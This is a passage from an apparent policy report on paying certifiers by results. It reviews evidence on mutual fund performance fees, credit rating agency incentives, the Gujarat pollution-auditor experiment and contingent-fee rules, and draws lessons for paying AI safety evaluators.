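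A companion paper, *On the Regulation of Fee Structures in Mutual Funds*, was more critical of the law. In its model, bonus-only fees made some parties better off than symmetric fees did without hurting others, and produced less volatility. If the law requires symmetry and forbids borrowing to invest, the model predicts that advisers will charge a flat fee with no performance component. Most US mutual funds do this, which is weak evidence for the model, although the cost and complexity of symmetric fees would also explain it.

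### Using the benchmark to steer

*Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2022) offers the best recent defence of symmetric fees, using the same undoing trick to the investor's advantage. It assumes that the manager knows more than investors about the market's prospects but has a different appetite for risk. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund earns 1% of its final value and, given what the manager knows, would put 40% of it in shares. The manager's pay then carries the same risk as $400,000 of shares, which is 1% of the fund's $40 million holding. The investors are willing to take more risk and would like the fund to hold more shares.

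If the investors add a symmetric fee of 1% of the gap between the fund's return and that of a benchmark holding only shares, the manager has a 2% stake in the fund but loses 1% of whatever the benchmark earns. To get back to the preferred exposure of $400,000, the manager raises the fund's holding of shares to $70 million. The manager's exposure is then 2% of $70 million, or $1.4 million, minus $1 million for the benchmark. The fee has moved the fund from 40% to 70% in shares without changing the manager's risk, so the investors owe the manager no extra pay for the move.

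However, investors must choose the benchmark without knowing what the manager knows, so the benchmark pulls the fund towards shares even when the manager has bad news. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero found that the benefit usually outweighs this drawback. For some pairings of manager and investor, the best symmetric contract captured at least 98% of the value of the manager's information. Bonus-only fees did worse because a manager cannot cancel out the risk in those fees as precisely.

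This defence conflicts with Admati and Pfleiderer's result mainly because of an assumption about how much risk people want. In an earlier version of *Carrot and Stick* (2020), Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero explained that the benchmark is useless if people want a fixed number of dollars at risk however rich they are, because investors can then get the holding they want just by adjusting the manager's share of the fund. The two researchers assumed instead that people want a fixed fraction of their wealth at risk, which is closer to how investors behave. Adjusting the manager's share then doesn't change the fund's mix of assets, so investors use the benchmark to change it.

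Two assumptions limit this defence. The first is that the contract has no cap or floor and the manager trades continuously to keep pay above zero. Every fund in Elton and colleagues' data had limits that would prevent the cancellation. The second is that the manager gets information without effort, which leaves out moral hazard, the main reason to consider symmetric pay for AI evaluators.

### Variance goes unpunished

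Under an uncapped symmetric contract, expected pay is a + b(E − B), where E is the average result, so it doesn't depend on the spread of results. An adviser who cares only about average pay neither gains nor loses by making a fund ten times as volatile, and may do so for another reason, such as attracting attention.

Symmetric pay still rewards risks that raise the average return, whether or not they suit the investor. Elton and colleagues point out that a manager with no skill can expect a bonus by holding a fund that amplifies the index's movements. A fund that moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the index beats it by two percentage points when it rises 10% and trails it by two when it falls 10%. Since shares have a positive expected return and the formula makes no deduction for the extra risk, the manager comes out ahead on average.

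A recipient who dislikes risk will still avoid some of it, but only in proportion to how much of their own pay is at stake, which may be tiny compared with the harm to others. To penalize variance directly, the contract has to do the opposite of a bonus and take away more for poor results than it adds for good ones. Grinblatt and Titman (1989) found that performance fees of this kind avoid bad incentives about risk for managers who buy and hold or regularly rebalance. If the adviser in the first example lost 2 for each point below the benchmark and gained 1 for each point above it, the gamble would lower expected pay by 5. An equally large swing that the adviser did nothing to cause would also lower it by 5, and an adviser facing those terms would want higher base pay.

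## What happened to risk when fund managers were paid this way?

Fund advisers choose their own fees, which makes it hard to measure how a fee affects risk. If funds with symmetric fees take more risk than others, the fee may have encouraged it, or bold managers may have been more willing to accept the fee. The 1970 law is the best way around this problem because it forced some advisers to change fees they had chosen freely.

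*Performance fee contract change and mutual fund risk* (Golec and Starks, 2004) compared funds that lost their one-sided performance fees with randomly selected funds that had no performance fee and with funds that could keep theirs. *The Costs and Benefits of Performance Fees in Mutual Funds* (Servaes and Sigurdsson, 2020) describes the result as a fall in risk at 35 growth funds. *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Wang, 2024) describes it as a smaller rise in risk than in a control sample. Under both descriptions, the funds that lost their fees became less risky relative to the others.

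This is the strongest evidence that one-sided fees cause risk-taking, because a general change in the market should have affected the comparison groups too. But the sample was small, at 35 funds, and it wasn't random. Advisers who had chosen one-sided fees may have been running unusually risky funds, and unusually high risk tends to fall back towards normal even without a new law. The law also let these advisers switch to either a symmetric or a flat fee, so the comparison can't establish that symmetric fees are safer than flat ones.

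The affected funds also lost shareholders and assets, while the other funds changed little or grew. Ma and colleagues conclude that shareholders disliked the ban, which fits Li and Tiwari's warning that restricting one-sided fees may be costly. Some investors may instead have bought these funds as short-term bets and left when the funds became less risky. If so, their departure is weak evidence about whether the ban was good for ordinary savers.

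### Symmetric fees compared with flat fees

Elton and colleagues studied US funds with symmetric fees from 1990 to 1999, a sample that grew from 40 funds to 108. Each year they compared each fund with four randomly selected funds of the same type that had no performance fees. The funds with symmetric fees followed their benchmarks more loosely. The gap between a fund's monthly return and its benchmark's had a variance 37% higher than in the comparison group. The difference was 49% among ordinary share funds and negligible among international funds.

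The method may have exaggerated this difference. Flat-fee funds often have no official benchmark, so Elton and colleagues matched each one to the index it followed most closely. They measured the symmetric-fee funds against the indices in their contracts, some of which were a poor match. A poor match alone can make a fund look risky by this measure. In nine cases, the benchmark accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the fund's returns.

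The average fund in the sample moved only about 0.95% for every 1% move in its benchmark, so the funds were not trying to earn bonuses by amplifying the index's movements. Elton and colleagues called this one of the big puzzles in their data. Because the market was rising, the funds' low exposure to it reduced their returns by 0.046% a month, almost exactly cancelling the 0.048% that they earned above what their risks would justify. As a result, advisers earned bonuses 234 times and suffered penalties 232 times, and the average adjustment was a penalty of 0.006% of assets.

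Investors' risk-adjusted returns were still 0.084% a month higher than in the comparison funds, or about 1% a year. Lower expenses accounted for a little under half of this advantage and better stock selection for the rest. When Elton and colleagues compared each fund with the flat-fee fund closest to it in size, the expense advantage shrank by more than half, but the conclusions held. They could not tell whether the fee had motivated managers to work harder or skilled managers had adopted it to advertise their skill.

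### What managers did after a bad start

Elton and colleagues tested whether a cap and floor make managers take more risk when behind and less when ahead. They took share funds whose fees depended on 36 months of performance, ranked them after 24 months, and measured how much the variance around the benchmark changed over the last 12. The variance rose by 58% in the worst-performing fifth of funds, 43% in the whole sample and 24% in the best-performing fifth. The difference between the best and worst fifths was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard.

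The pattern was stronger when the 36 months were split in half. The table shows how much the variance rose from the first 18 months to the second.

| Performance in the first 18 months | Funds with symmetric fees | Funds without performance fees |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 25% | 42% |
| All funds | 57% | 67% |
| Worst fifth | 99% | 53% |

Variance rose in every group, and the average fund without a performance fee had the larger rise, so the fee did not cause the general increase. But the rise depended more on past results under symmetric fees. The worst performers' variance under those fees rose by 74 percentage points more than the best performers' did, compared with a difference of 11 points among funds without a performance fee.

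The test compares each fund with its own past, so selection explains this pattern less easily than it explains a difference in average risk. Other causes are still possible. Each fifth in the first test contained only 55 observations, and the 36-month periods overlapped, so one fund's long run of bad results could count several times. The contracts also used rolling periods, which have no final deadline. If a manager gambled in the last 12 months of one period, the result would also count in later periods.

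Researchers have also argued about how to measure such behaviour. Ma and colleagues trace the dispute to 1996, when Brown, Harlow and Starks reported that funds trailing at mid-year raised their volatility more than the leaders did. Busse argued in 2001 that the effect came from biases in monthly data. Schwarz found another bias in 2012, in the way researchers sorted the funds, but the effect survived when he corrected for it. These studies concern the incentive to attract new investors, which exists under flat fees too. The extra risk doesn't seem to help investors, since Huang, Sialm and Zhang found in 2011 that funds that shifted their risk performed worse.

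### One-sided fees in Europe

European rules allowed bonus-only fees, the contract that Congress banned, so funds there provide a much larger sample of them. Servaes and Sigurdsson studied share funds on sale in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 2001 to 2011, a sample of more than 100,000 fund-years. Over 7% of the funds charged a performance fee, typically 20% of any return above the target. Only about 12% of these fees had a cap. At most that share can have been symmetric, because an uncapped symmetric fee could leave the adviser owing money to investors.

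Servaes and Sigurdsson found essentially no difference in volatility between funds with performance fees and other funds, whereas higher volatility would be expected if bonuses made managers reckless. The returns of performance-fee funds deviated about 7% more from those typical of their category. Uncapped fees accounted for all of this extra deviation, and funds with capped fees stayed closer to their category than other performance-fee funds did. The capped group included any symmetric fees but also bonuses with a ceiling, so this is better evidence about caps than about symmetry.

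Servaes and Sigurdsson also tested whether funds raised their risk during the year to win a bonus. Funds on course to miss their bonus at mid-year did not, but funds close to the threshold did, which makes sense because a small gain there can earn a bonus. A fund about 15 percentage points further from the threshold changed its daily volatility by 0.075 percentage points less, where typical daily volatility was 1.1%. This effect almost disappeared in funds with a high-water mark, a rule that the fund must regain its previous peak before the adviser can earn another bonus. That supports the argument in Registered Funds Alert that a duty to make up losses can restrain a bonus-only fee, although the advisers who accepted the rule may have been more cautious to begin with.

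Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, offer a reason why the overall effect on risk was so small. A good result increases this period's bonus and also future fees, because it enlarges the fund. They estimated both effects for European and offshore funds between 2001 and 2010, of which 1,573 charged bonus-only fees. For the average fund with a market benchmark, one more percentage point of return was worth $184,000 in the current bonus and $388,000 in later fees, assuming investors stay for ten years.

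The two incentives can have opposite effects on risk, because an adviser with valuable future fees has more to lose if the fund fails. When the incentive from the current bonus rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between funds), the fund's own risk, separate from the benchmark's, rose by 0.065 standard deviations if long-term incentives were weak and by only 0.005 if they were strong. Even the larger figure is modest, and Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino found no firm effect on performance. They used the same database of fee contracts as Servaes and Sigurdsson, so the two studies are not independent tests.

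Single-country studies disagree about performance. According to Servaes and Sigurdsson, one study of Italian funds in 2006 found no effect on either risk or performance, while another found that Spanish funds with performance fees earned better risk-adjusted returns than others. Hamdani, Kandel, Mugerman and Yafeh (2017) studied a regulatory experiment in Israel and found that performance fees improved the risk-adjusted returns of the pension funds that introduced them. Risk-adjusted returns can improve through higher returns, lower risk or both, so the Israeli result does not show whether risk rose or fell.

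### The manager may have a different contract

Investors pay the adviser, a company, which then pays the person who picks the shares. The 1970 law covers only the contract between investors and the adviser. Since 2005, US funds have had to disclose how they pay their managers, and Ma and colleagues report that most managers have bonuses for good performance, judged over three years on average. About half of funds also disclose the size of the bonus relative to salary. Of those, about 70% offer a maximum bonus at least as large as the salary, and 35% offer more than twice the salary, according to Shareholder Forum's *Portfolio Manager* (2018). These figures may not be typical because funds volunteer them.

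A fund can therefore charge a symmetric or flat fee while its manager's bonus is one-sided. These bonuses seem to affect risk as theory predicts. *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?* (Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, 2019) found that US mutual fund managers with one-sided contracts took more risk in the second half of the year if they were close to their benchmark at mid-year. Servaes and Sigurdsson found the same pattern around the bonus threshold in Europe.

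Hidden bonuses also make it harder to detect any effect of symmetric fees compared with flat fees. Elton and colleagues acknowledged that some managers in their flat-fee group would have had incentive contracts. An AI evaluation company with a symmetric fee could create the same problem by giving its staff bonuses for successes and no penalties for failures.

The bonuses may matter less in some countries than in others. Swedish data show a surprisingly weak link between managers' pay and their results, according to Ma and colleagues, but a study of US Census records found a strong one. In the US study, a rise of one percentage point in a manager's average abnormal return over three years came with a 5.3% rise in pay. The researchers attributed this mainly to the new money that good results attract. An adviser with a flat fee earns more when its fund grows, so it has a reason to reward managers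 for good results.

The risk of losing their jobs also works partly like a penalty for managers. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele found in 2009 that managers who were behind took less risk when dismissal was their main concern, and more when pay was. The symmetric-fee funds of the 1990s fit this finding. Of the 28 that used outside firms, 22 changed managers during the study, compared with 22 of the 80 that used their own staff. The outside managers followed their benchmarks more closely than the inside managers, and about as closely as managers in the flat-fee group.

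But *Risk of Outsourcing* (2026) finds that the threat of losing the contract can encourage outside advisers to shift risk mid-year. The median adviser in its sample runs only one fund, so losing the contract would take its income close to zero. These findings may be compatible, because the threat should restrain an adviser who expects to keep the contract, but one who has probably lost it has little reason to avoid a further loss. In the second case, the threat has the same effect as the floor on a symmetric fee.

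### How much does the benchmark matter?

In Europe, the choice of benchmark affected investors' returns much more clearly than their risk. Servaes and Sigurdsson found that funds with performance fees returned 0.50% a year less than other funds, after costs and adjustment for risk. Funds that collected a bonus on any return above zero did worst, trailing by about 2.5% a year. Suppose such a fund gains 5% in a year when the market gains 10%. With a 20% performance fee, the adviser still earns a bonus of 1% of assets.

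Most performance-fee funds had a market benchmark and no other minimum return to beat, and these showed little sign of trailing. One small group trailed by more than 2% a year, even though it seemed to have the strictest terms of all, with a market benchmark, a minimum return and a high-water mark. Its benchmarks were easy enough to make the other two conditions much less demanding than they looked. Servaes and Sigurdsson found that the group's benchmarks returned about 0.18 percentage points a month less than those of similar funds with neither extra condition.

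When the same person ran both kinds of fund at the same time, the fund with the performance fee returned at least 0.50% a year less, so poor managers do not explain these results. Higher costs explain over half of the shortfall, since performance-fee funds charged roughly 0.30 to 0.35 percentage points more in total. Their basic management fees seem to have been no lower than other funds', although the data on basic fees came from a later date.

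US advisers also had some freedom to choose easy benchmarks, despite the SEC's guidance. Of the 80 funds with inside managers that Elton and colleagues studied, 20 used the average return of other mutual funds, which is easier to beat than an index because it is net of expenses. None of the 28 funds with outside managers did this. Four funds from the firm Sexton used customised indices, but the firm had kept no record of the indices' past values or of exactly how it had calculated them. A payer in AI would need to keep such records itself, because there is no published index of safety outcomes and the party being paid might not keep them.

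Funds choose flattering benchmarks even when no fee depends on them. The SEC requires each fund to compare its returns with at least one broad index. Ma and colleagues cite Mullally and Rossi (2023), who show that funds add indices with low past returns and drop those with high ones. Chen, Evans and Sun (2023) found that mismatched benchmarks had become much less common since 2008, as specialised funds adopted indices that suited them better.

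A symmetric fee does not protect investors from an easy benchmark. For the adviser who earns 100 plus or minus 10 for each point above or below the index, lowering the benchmark by two points adds 20 to the fee whatever the fund's result, just as raising the base fee to 120 would. A bonus-only fee also rises by 20 if the fund beats the original benchmark, but stays at 100 if the fund trails it by three points. An adviser with an uncapped symmetric fee therefore gains at least as much from an easy benchmark as one with a bonus-only fee. Under the symmetric fee, the lower benchmark does not give the adviser more reason to gamble, because each point of performance is still worth 10.

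This may be why the European and US evidence looks so different. The fall in risk after 1970 came from removing one-sided fees, while the poor European returns came mostly from benchmarks that were missing or easy to beat. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero's case for symmetric fees also depends on investors choosing the appropriate benchmark. In the US sample, bonuses and penalties almost balanced, which suggests most benchmarks there were reasonably fair.

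### Advisers who gave up the fee

Advisers can also escape a symmetric fee by dropping it. Of the funds that Elton and colleagues followed, 18 dropped the fee during the 1990s, and all had been incurring penalties. Six merged with other funds and three closed, at the time or soon afterwards. The other nine kept the same managers, and their expenses rose by an average of 0.16% of assets. The SEC's rules on cancelled contracts could hold an adviser to the lower fee only until the measuring period ended.

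Some European advisers eased their terms instead. In an average year, about 1% of fund classes with a market benchmark abandoned it, and Servaes and Sigurdsson found that trailing the benchmark in the previous year raised the chance by 0.84 percentage points. Cuts to the minimum return were more common. They affected 22% of the fund classes that had one and were slightly more likely after a bad year. Some of those cuts may just have followed interest rates, because some minimum returns were tied to them.

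New funds kept adopting symmetric fees even as others dropped them, and 86 started using them during the 1990s. Marketing may have been one reason. Elton and colleagues estimated that new investment made funds with the fee grow about 10 percentage points a year faster than similar funds without it. The size of the bonus or penalty made no difference to this growth, so investors seem to have responded to the fee's existence rather than to what it revealed about the manager. In Europe, performance fees attracted no extra money, and the worst-performing funds that charged them received less new money than funds that performed equally badly without the fee.

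## What is known about paying rating agencies and auditors by results?

A fund manager produces the result that sets the fee, whereas rating agencies, auditors and AI evaluators only judge what other people have made. An agency that rates a company's bonds does almost nothing to help the company repay them. The agency's care shows only in how well its verdicts match what happens later, so whoever pays the agency has to look at both the verdict and the outcome.

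Congress required symmetric fees because fund managers might gamble with investors' money. A certifier has no portfolio to gamble with, but it can guess instead of doing the work, or report whichever verdict pays best. A manager whose fund earned 3% can't report a 12% return, but an agency can issue a high rating without examining what it is rating. The verdict can also make it impossible to check whether it was right, for example when a low rating stops investors from funding a project.

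Much of the thinking about these problems comes from work on credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default. The company that issues the debt usually pays for the rating. Agencies gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Afterwards, economists and lawyers proposed several ways to tie the agencies' income to their accuracy.

### Which verdicts should a payer reward?

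Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, worked out the best contract for a rating agency whose effort nobody can see. In their model, a firm needs money for a project that may be good or bad, and not even the firm knows which. The agency studies the project and gets a signal that is right with probability ½ + e, where e is its effort, between 0 and ½, so with no effort the signal is no better than a coin toss. More effort costs the agency more.

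Investors fund the project only after a high rating, so three things can happen: a high rating followed by success, a high rating followed by failure, or a low rating, after which there is no project to observe. The contract can set a different fee for each, but limited liability means no fee can be negative.

In the paper's numerical example, good projects succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 30%. The table uses those rates to compare an agency that makes no effort with a careful one whose signal is right 80% of the time.

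| Event | Half of projects good: no effort | Half good: careful | One in five good: no effort | One in five good: careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating, then success | 30% | 39% | 21% | 19% |
| High rating, then failure | 20% | 11% | 29% | 13% |
| Low rating | 50% | 50% | 50% | 68% |

When half of the projects are good, careful rating makes high ratings followed by success more common but doesn't change the number of low ratings. A fee for low ratings would therefore not encourage care. When only one project in five is good, careful rating produces many more low ratings and slightly fewer high ratings followed by success, so a fee for successes would reward carelessness.

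The paper's first proposition generalises this. The payer should pay only for the event whose probability effort raises by the largest proportion. When the prior (the chance, before any rating, that the project is good) is above a cutoff, the agency should earn a fee only for a high rating followed by success. Below the cutoff, it should earn a fee only for a low rating. The cutoff is 1/(1 + √(p/q)), where p and q are the success rates of good and bad projects, and it is 0.366 in the example.

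This contract pays mainly for whichever outcome gives the most information about effort. That depends on what everyone believed beforehand, so gains and losses need not be equal. For an AI evaluator, the contract would pay mainly for findings of danger when most models are dangerous, and for confirmed findings of safety when most are safe.

### What if the agency can lie?

The first proposition assumes that the agency reports its signal honestly. If half of the projects are good and the agency is paid 100 whenever a project it rated highly succeeds, a careful, honest agency earns 39 on average. An agency that does no work and rates every project highly earns 60 on average, because 60% of projects succeed.

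Kashyap and Kovrijnykh show that a payer who faces this risk must also pay for low ratings. If a low rating earns 50, the careful agency makes 39 + 25 = 64 on average, compared with 60 for always rating high and 50 for always rating low. The agency then does better by being careful, as long as care costs it less than 4.

A drawback of this fix is that the fee for a low rating depends on the rating alone, since there is no outcome to compare it with. The same problem would arise if an AI evaluator's warning stopped a release. Nobody could test the warning, but if the evaluator earned nothing for it, it would have a reason never to give one.

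The incentive to take care is also fragile. If a new kind of project is harder to assess than the payer expected, and care costs 5 instead of 3, the agency does better by giving every project a high rating without assessing it. The same result holds in the general model when the prior is favourable and the extra difficulty is unexpected. This fits the crisis reasonably well, because agencies made most of their mistakes on new mortgage products and did much better on ordinary corporate bonds. AI evaluators would often face such surprises, since each generation of models can do things the previous one could not.

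In the model, a larger fee gets more effort from the agency, but the payer cannot afford as much as it would want if it could observe effort, because the fee required would leave the firm with a loss. Without limited liability, the payer could solve this by selling the agency the whole project, so that the agency bore every gain and loss. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh dismiss the milder option of making agencies invest in what they rate, because agencies rate trillions of dollars of debt a year and could never hold enough of it.

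### Slow to admit mistakes

Paying for accuracy can also discourage an agency from correcting itself. Suppose an agency gives a project a high rating, the project fails in its first year, and the firm needs more money for a second year. The agency should reassess the project and probably downgrade it. To make reassessment worthwhile, the payer must offer a fee for a downgrade after a failure. But an agency that expects this fee has less to lose from a careless first rating.

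As a compromise, the best contract pays less for a downgrade than would be ideal once the mistake has happened. It may even pay nothing for a downgrade and instead reward the agency if it keeps the high rating and the project succeeds. Either way, the agency works too little on the second rating, and bad projects keep their high ratings too often. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh stress that this delay in downgrading is part of the best available contract, because removing it would make the first ratings worse.

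Real agencies are slow in this way. The paper cites a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that 75% of the fall in a typical corporate bond's price around a downgrade happens before the agency announces it. Many other things could cause such delays, such as not wanting to offend the issuer. Having a different agency do the second review would seem to avoid the trade-off, although the paper's model has only one agency. Similarly, using a different evaluator might work for reassessing an AI model that is already on the market, since the one that first called it safe may be the wrong one to ask again.

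Kashyap and Kovrijnykh caution that "outcome-contingent fees should not be interpreted literally". They use the fees as a simple stand-in for reputation. In a longer version of the model, the agency charges a flat fee in advance, and the fee it can charge next time rises or falls with its record. The model is therefore weak evidence for contracts that tie fees to results, because the desire for a good reputation may already provide much of the incentive.

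### Does it matter who hires the agency?

In the model, who orders the rating affects its accuracy when the project is worth funding even without one. The firm can raise money anyway, so it won't pay much for a rating, and the agency puts in little effort for a low fee. Investors buy more accurate ratings than the firm does, but they sometimes do so when the information isn't worth its cost. When nobody would fund the project without a rating, the accuracy is the same whoever orders it. By analogy, a developer that is free to release an AI model without an outside evaluation will probably pay less for a thorough one than a developer that needs an evaluation before release.

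Competition makes the problem worse if the firm chooses the agency. Agencies win business by cutting fees, and lower fees mean less effort. Competition would not push down fees and effort in this way if a public planner always picked the most accurate agency.

Evidence from the 1970s suggests that rating agencies give higher ratings when issuers pay them. Between 1971 and June 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for ratings while its rival Moody's charged issuers. Jiang and colleagues, in a 2012 study cited by Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, found that Moody's gave systematically higher ratings in those years. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match. Competition between agencies also appears to raise ratings. A third agency, Fitch, grew quickly after 1997, and Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults in the industries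 where Fitch gained the most market share.

Calomiris argues in *The Debasement of Ratings* that it doesn't matter who pays the rating agency, because investors wanted inflated ratings too. Regulations limited pension funds, insurers and banks to highly rated debt, and a generous rating let their managers buy riskier securities with higher returns. Calomiris recounts that one agency, dropped from a deal for being too strict, warned a large investor not to buy. The investor replied, "we have to put our money to work."

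His figures on commercial mortgage securities from 1993 to 2007 are better evidence than this anecdote. Issuers divided each deal into senior and junior layers, and could drop an agency from the junior ones if its ratings were too low. Where Fitch and Moody's had both rated the senior layer, Fitch alone rated 25% of the other layers and Moody's alone rated 7%. Moody's was generally stricter. Investors could have refused to buy layers that Moody's had not rated, but many evidently bought them.

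Calomiris is probably right about securities sold mainly to regulated institutions, but the shift at Standard & Poor's in 1974 is hard to explain if who pays never matters. The problem he describes could arise in AI if customers and investors would rather have a model soon than an accurate report on it. Changing who pays would not help if the new payer also wanted a favorable report.

### Proposals to make agencies pay for mistakes

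Reputation should restrain a rating agency least when it rates a new type of product. Hunt points out in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* that the agency has no reputation for rating that product, so it has none to lose. Waiting until it can rate the product well also means giving up early income. At Moody's cost of capital, 11% to 12% a year, the first seven or so years of a steady income are worth as much as all the later years combined. An agency can therefore make more money by issuing poor ratings immediately, even if their failure later shuts it out of that market.

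Under Hunt's "disclose or disgorge" remedy, an agency would hand over its profits from rating a new type of product if the ratings proved worse than a set standard, unless it had warned at the start that the ratings were of low quality. Nobody would have to prove that the agency meant to deceive. But an agency that repays its profits ends up no worse off than if it had never rated the product. If regulators caught only half of the failures, careless rating would still be profitable on average, and Hunt accepts that the penalty might then have to be a multiple of the profits.

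Calomiris proposes a penalty that would apply to all ratings regulators rely on. Agencies would first have to attach numbers to each letter grade, giving the probability of default and the expected loss, because the same grade can represent very different risks. At the end of 2005, according to Moody's figures, securities built from pools of other debt (collateralized debt obligations) and rated Baa had a 20% chance of default within five years, while corporate bonds with the same rating had a 2% chance. If an agency's ratings of a product were persistently too generous, it would forfeit fees it had set aside as a bond, or lose its official status for several months.

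The test would have to run long enough to show with high confidence that the error was intentional. This protects an agency that was merely unlucky, but it requires many ratings of similar products. An AI evaluator that judges a few models a year might not produce enough ratings in its whole career for anyone to apply the test.

Both proposals contain penalties without bonuses, the reverse of the contracts that Congress banned. They target ratings that are too generous, and Calomiris's penalty would never fall on an agency that was too harsh. Issuers now discourage harsh ratings by avoiding the agencies that give them. If a public body chose the certifier, that pressure would disappear, and penalizing only generous errors could lead certifiers to raise needless alarms.

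Rhee (2014), in *On Duopoly and Compensation Games in the Credit Rating Industry*, proposes rewards as well as losses. The three largest agencies would each put a share of revenue, perhaps 5%, into a pool, and the one with the most accurate ratings over several years would win it. Because Fitch is much smaller than the others, there would be two contests. All three would compete for three times Fitch's contribution, and Moody's and Standard & Poor's would compete for the rest.

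Based on Rhee's revenue figures for 2011 and 2012, one year's contributions would be about $98 million each for the two larger agencies and $34 million for Fitch. Moody's would gain about $132 million by winning both contests and lose $98 million by losing both. Fitch would gain $68 million or lose $34 million. Rhee calls the incentives symmetric because the stakes are in proportion and the agencies' gains and losses sum to zero. They are not symmetric in the sense that defines a fulcrum fee, because Fitch could gain twice as much as it could lose.

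The contest removes much of the luck that would affect results under a fixed standard, because a recession that causes defaults everywhere hurts all three agencies' records. But a winner-take-all prize brings back the incentive to gamble. An agency in last place loses no more by falling further behind, so it might issue a few surprising ratings in the hope that they prove accurate. The agencies might also collude, though Rhee thinks regulators could overcome this obstacle.

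Listokin and Taibleson suggested in 2010 that issuers should pay rating agencies with the debt they rate. An agency that overrated a bond would then share the loss when the bond fell in value. A bond gains little if the issuer repays it and can lose most of its value in a default, so an agency would lose more from a bad mistake than it would gain from a good judgment.

Rhee calls paying agencies in the bonds they rate perhaps the most creative of the pay proposals but thinks it unworkable. An agency that could sell the bonds at once would have no stake in how they performed. If it had to keep them, it would run short of cash. Moody's had operating expenses of $1.65 billion in 2012 and paid most of them in cash. The agency could also hedge by buying investments that gain when the bonds fall. It might even have a reason to underrate the bonds, because if its fee were a fixed sum paid in bonds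 at the issue price, a low rating would reduce that price and get it more bonds.

None of these four proposals became law. Congress came closest to changing agencies' incentives with the Franken Amendment of 2010, under which a government agent would have chosen the agency for each complex security. This would have changed who hired the agencies, but their pay still would not have depended on accuracy. Congress did not enact it, and instead told the SEC to study the idea and gave it the power to act. Congress also required training standards and tests for the agencies' staff, which regulate how ratings are produced rather than how accurate they prove to be.

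The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to make rating agencies' mistakes more costly to them by removing their exemption from liability for misstatements in the official documents that accompany new securities. But the liability applied only if an agency consented to being named in those documents, and Moody's and others announced that they would not consent. Their caution is understandable, because an agency typically earns only 0.04% to 0.05% of a corporate bond's value, or $400,000 to $500,000 for rating a $1 billion bond. Such small fees also limit what any fee adjustment can do, because even forfeiting the entire fee would be trivial next to investors' losses. An AI evaluator facing a large potential penalty for a modest fee might likewise decline the work.

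### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on certifiers' pay comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where the law required certain plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants and placed about half under a new system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

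The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more or less according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

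Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations across all the pollutants measured. This cut matters more than the improvement in reporting, since it means that honest reports led the plants to behave better.

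Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants they audited under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding better auditors.

The experiment can't separate the effect of payment for accuracy from the effects of the other changes, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Payment for accuracy began in the second year for all the auditors in the new system at once, which left no group that had the other changes without it. Any further improvement that year could also have come from experience, or from auditors' growing belief that the back-checks were serious. The first three changes had already removed the plant's power to reward a friendly report, covered the cost of doing the work properly, and made lying risky.

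The accuracy payment also differed from a fulcrum fee for AI because it was based on comparing an auditor's reading with a second reading of the same chimney soon afterwards, so the auditor's accuracy could be judged without waiting for a disaster. Something similar might work for AI evaluation where a second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model. Repeating the test could reveal that the first team had been careless or dishonest, but not that both teams had used a test that missed the danger. Smoke readings avoid this problem because they measure the pollution directly.

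### Do the rules for auditors allow payment by results?

Financial auditors in the United States may not take contingent fees from the companies they audit. The rules are somewhat open to interpretation, because a fee can depend on the auditor's verdict, the later outcome, or whether the two match.

In a 2004 letter, the SEC's *Office of the Chief Accountant* confirmed that a contingent fee impairs an auditor's independence. The SEC defines a contingent fee as one that is not charged "unless a specified finding or result is attained", or whose amount otherwise depends on the finding or result of the service. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies, uses nearly the same words in its Rule 3521, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves PCAOB's New Ethics and Independence Rules*. So do Illinois's rules for accountants, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 1430.3020 Contingent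 Fees*.

A fee for a clean opinion breaks these rules. A fee for an accurate opinion almost certainly does too, because its amount depends on both what the auditor found and what happened later. A fee that depended only on later events, such as whether the client went bankrupt, is harder to classify. The first part of the definition might cover it if the auditor earned nothing unless the client survived. A symmetric fee that rose or fell from a base amount might fall outside the definition, because bankruptcy isn't the finding or result of the audit.

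The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have independent audits. Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, auditors may not work for "fees which are contingent on the result of the audit". "The result of the audit" naturally means the auditor's conclusions. The ban therefore covers fees that depend on the verdict and, most likely, fees that depend on its accuracy, but the article doesn't mention later outcomes.

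Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, a large AI developer may pay its auditor but may not make the fee, or its size, depend on the audit's results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law's yearly audits take it significantly further than the earlier California and New York laws.

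| Rule | Fee for the verdict | Fee for a verdict that matches the outcome | Fee for the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting rules | Barred | Almost certainly barred | Unclear |
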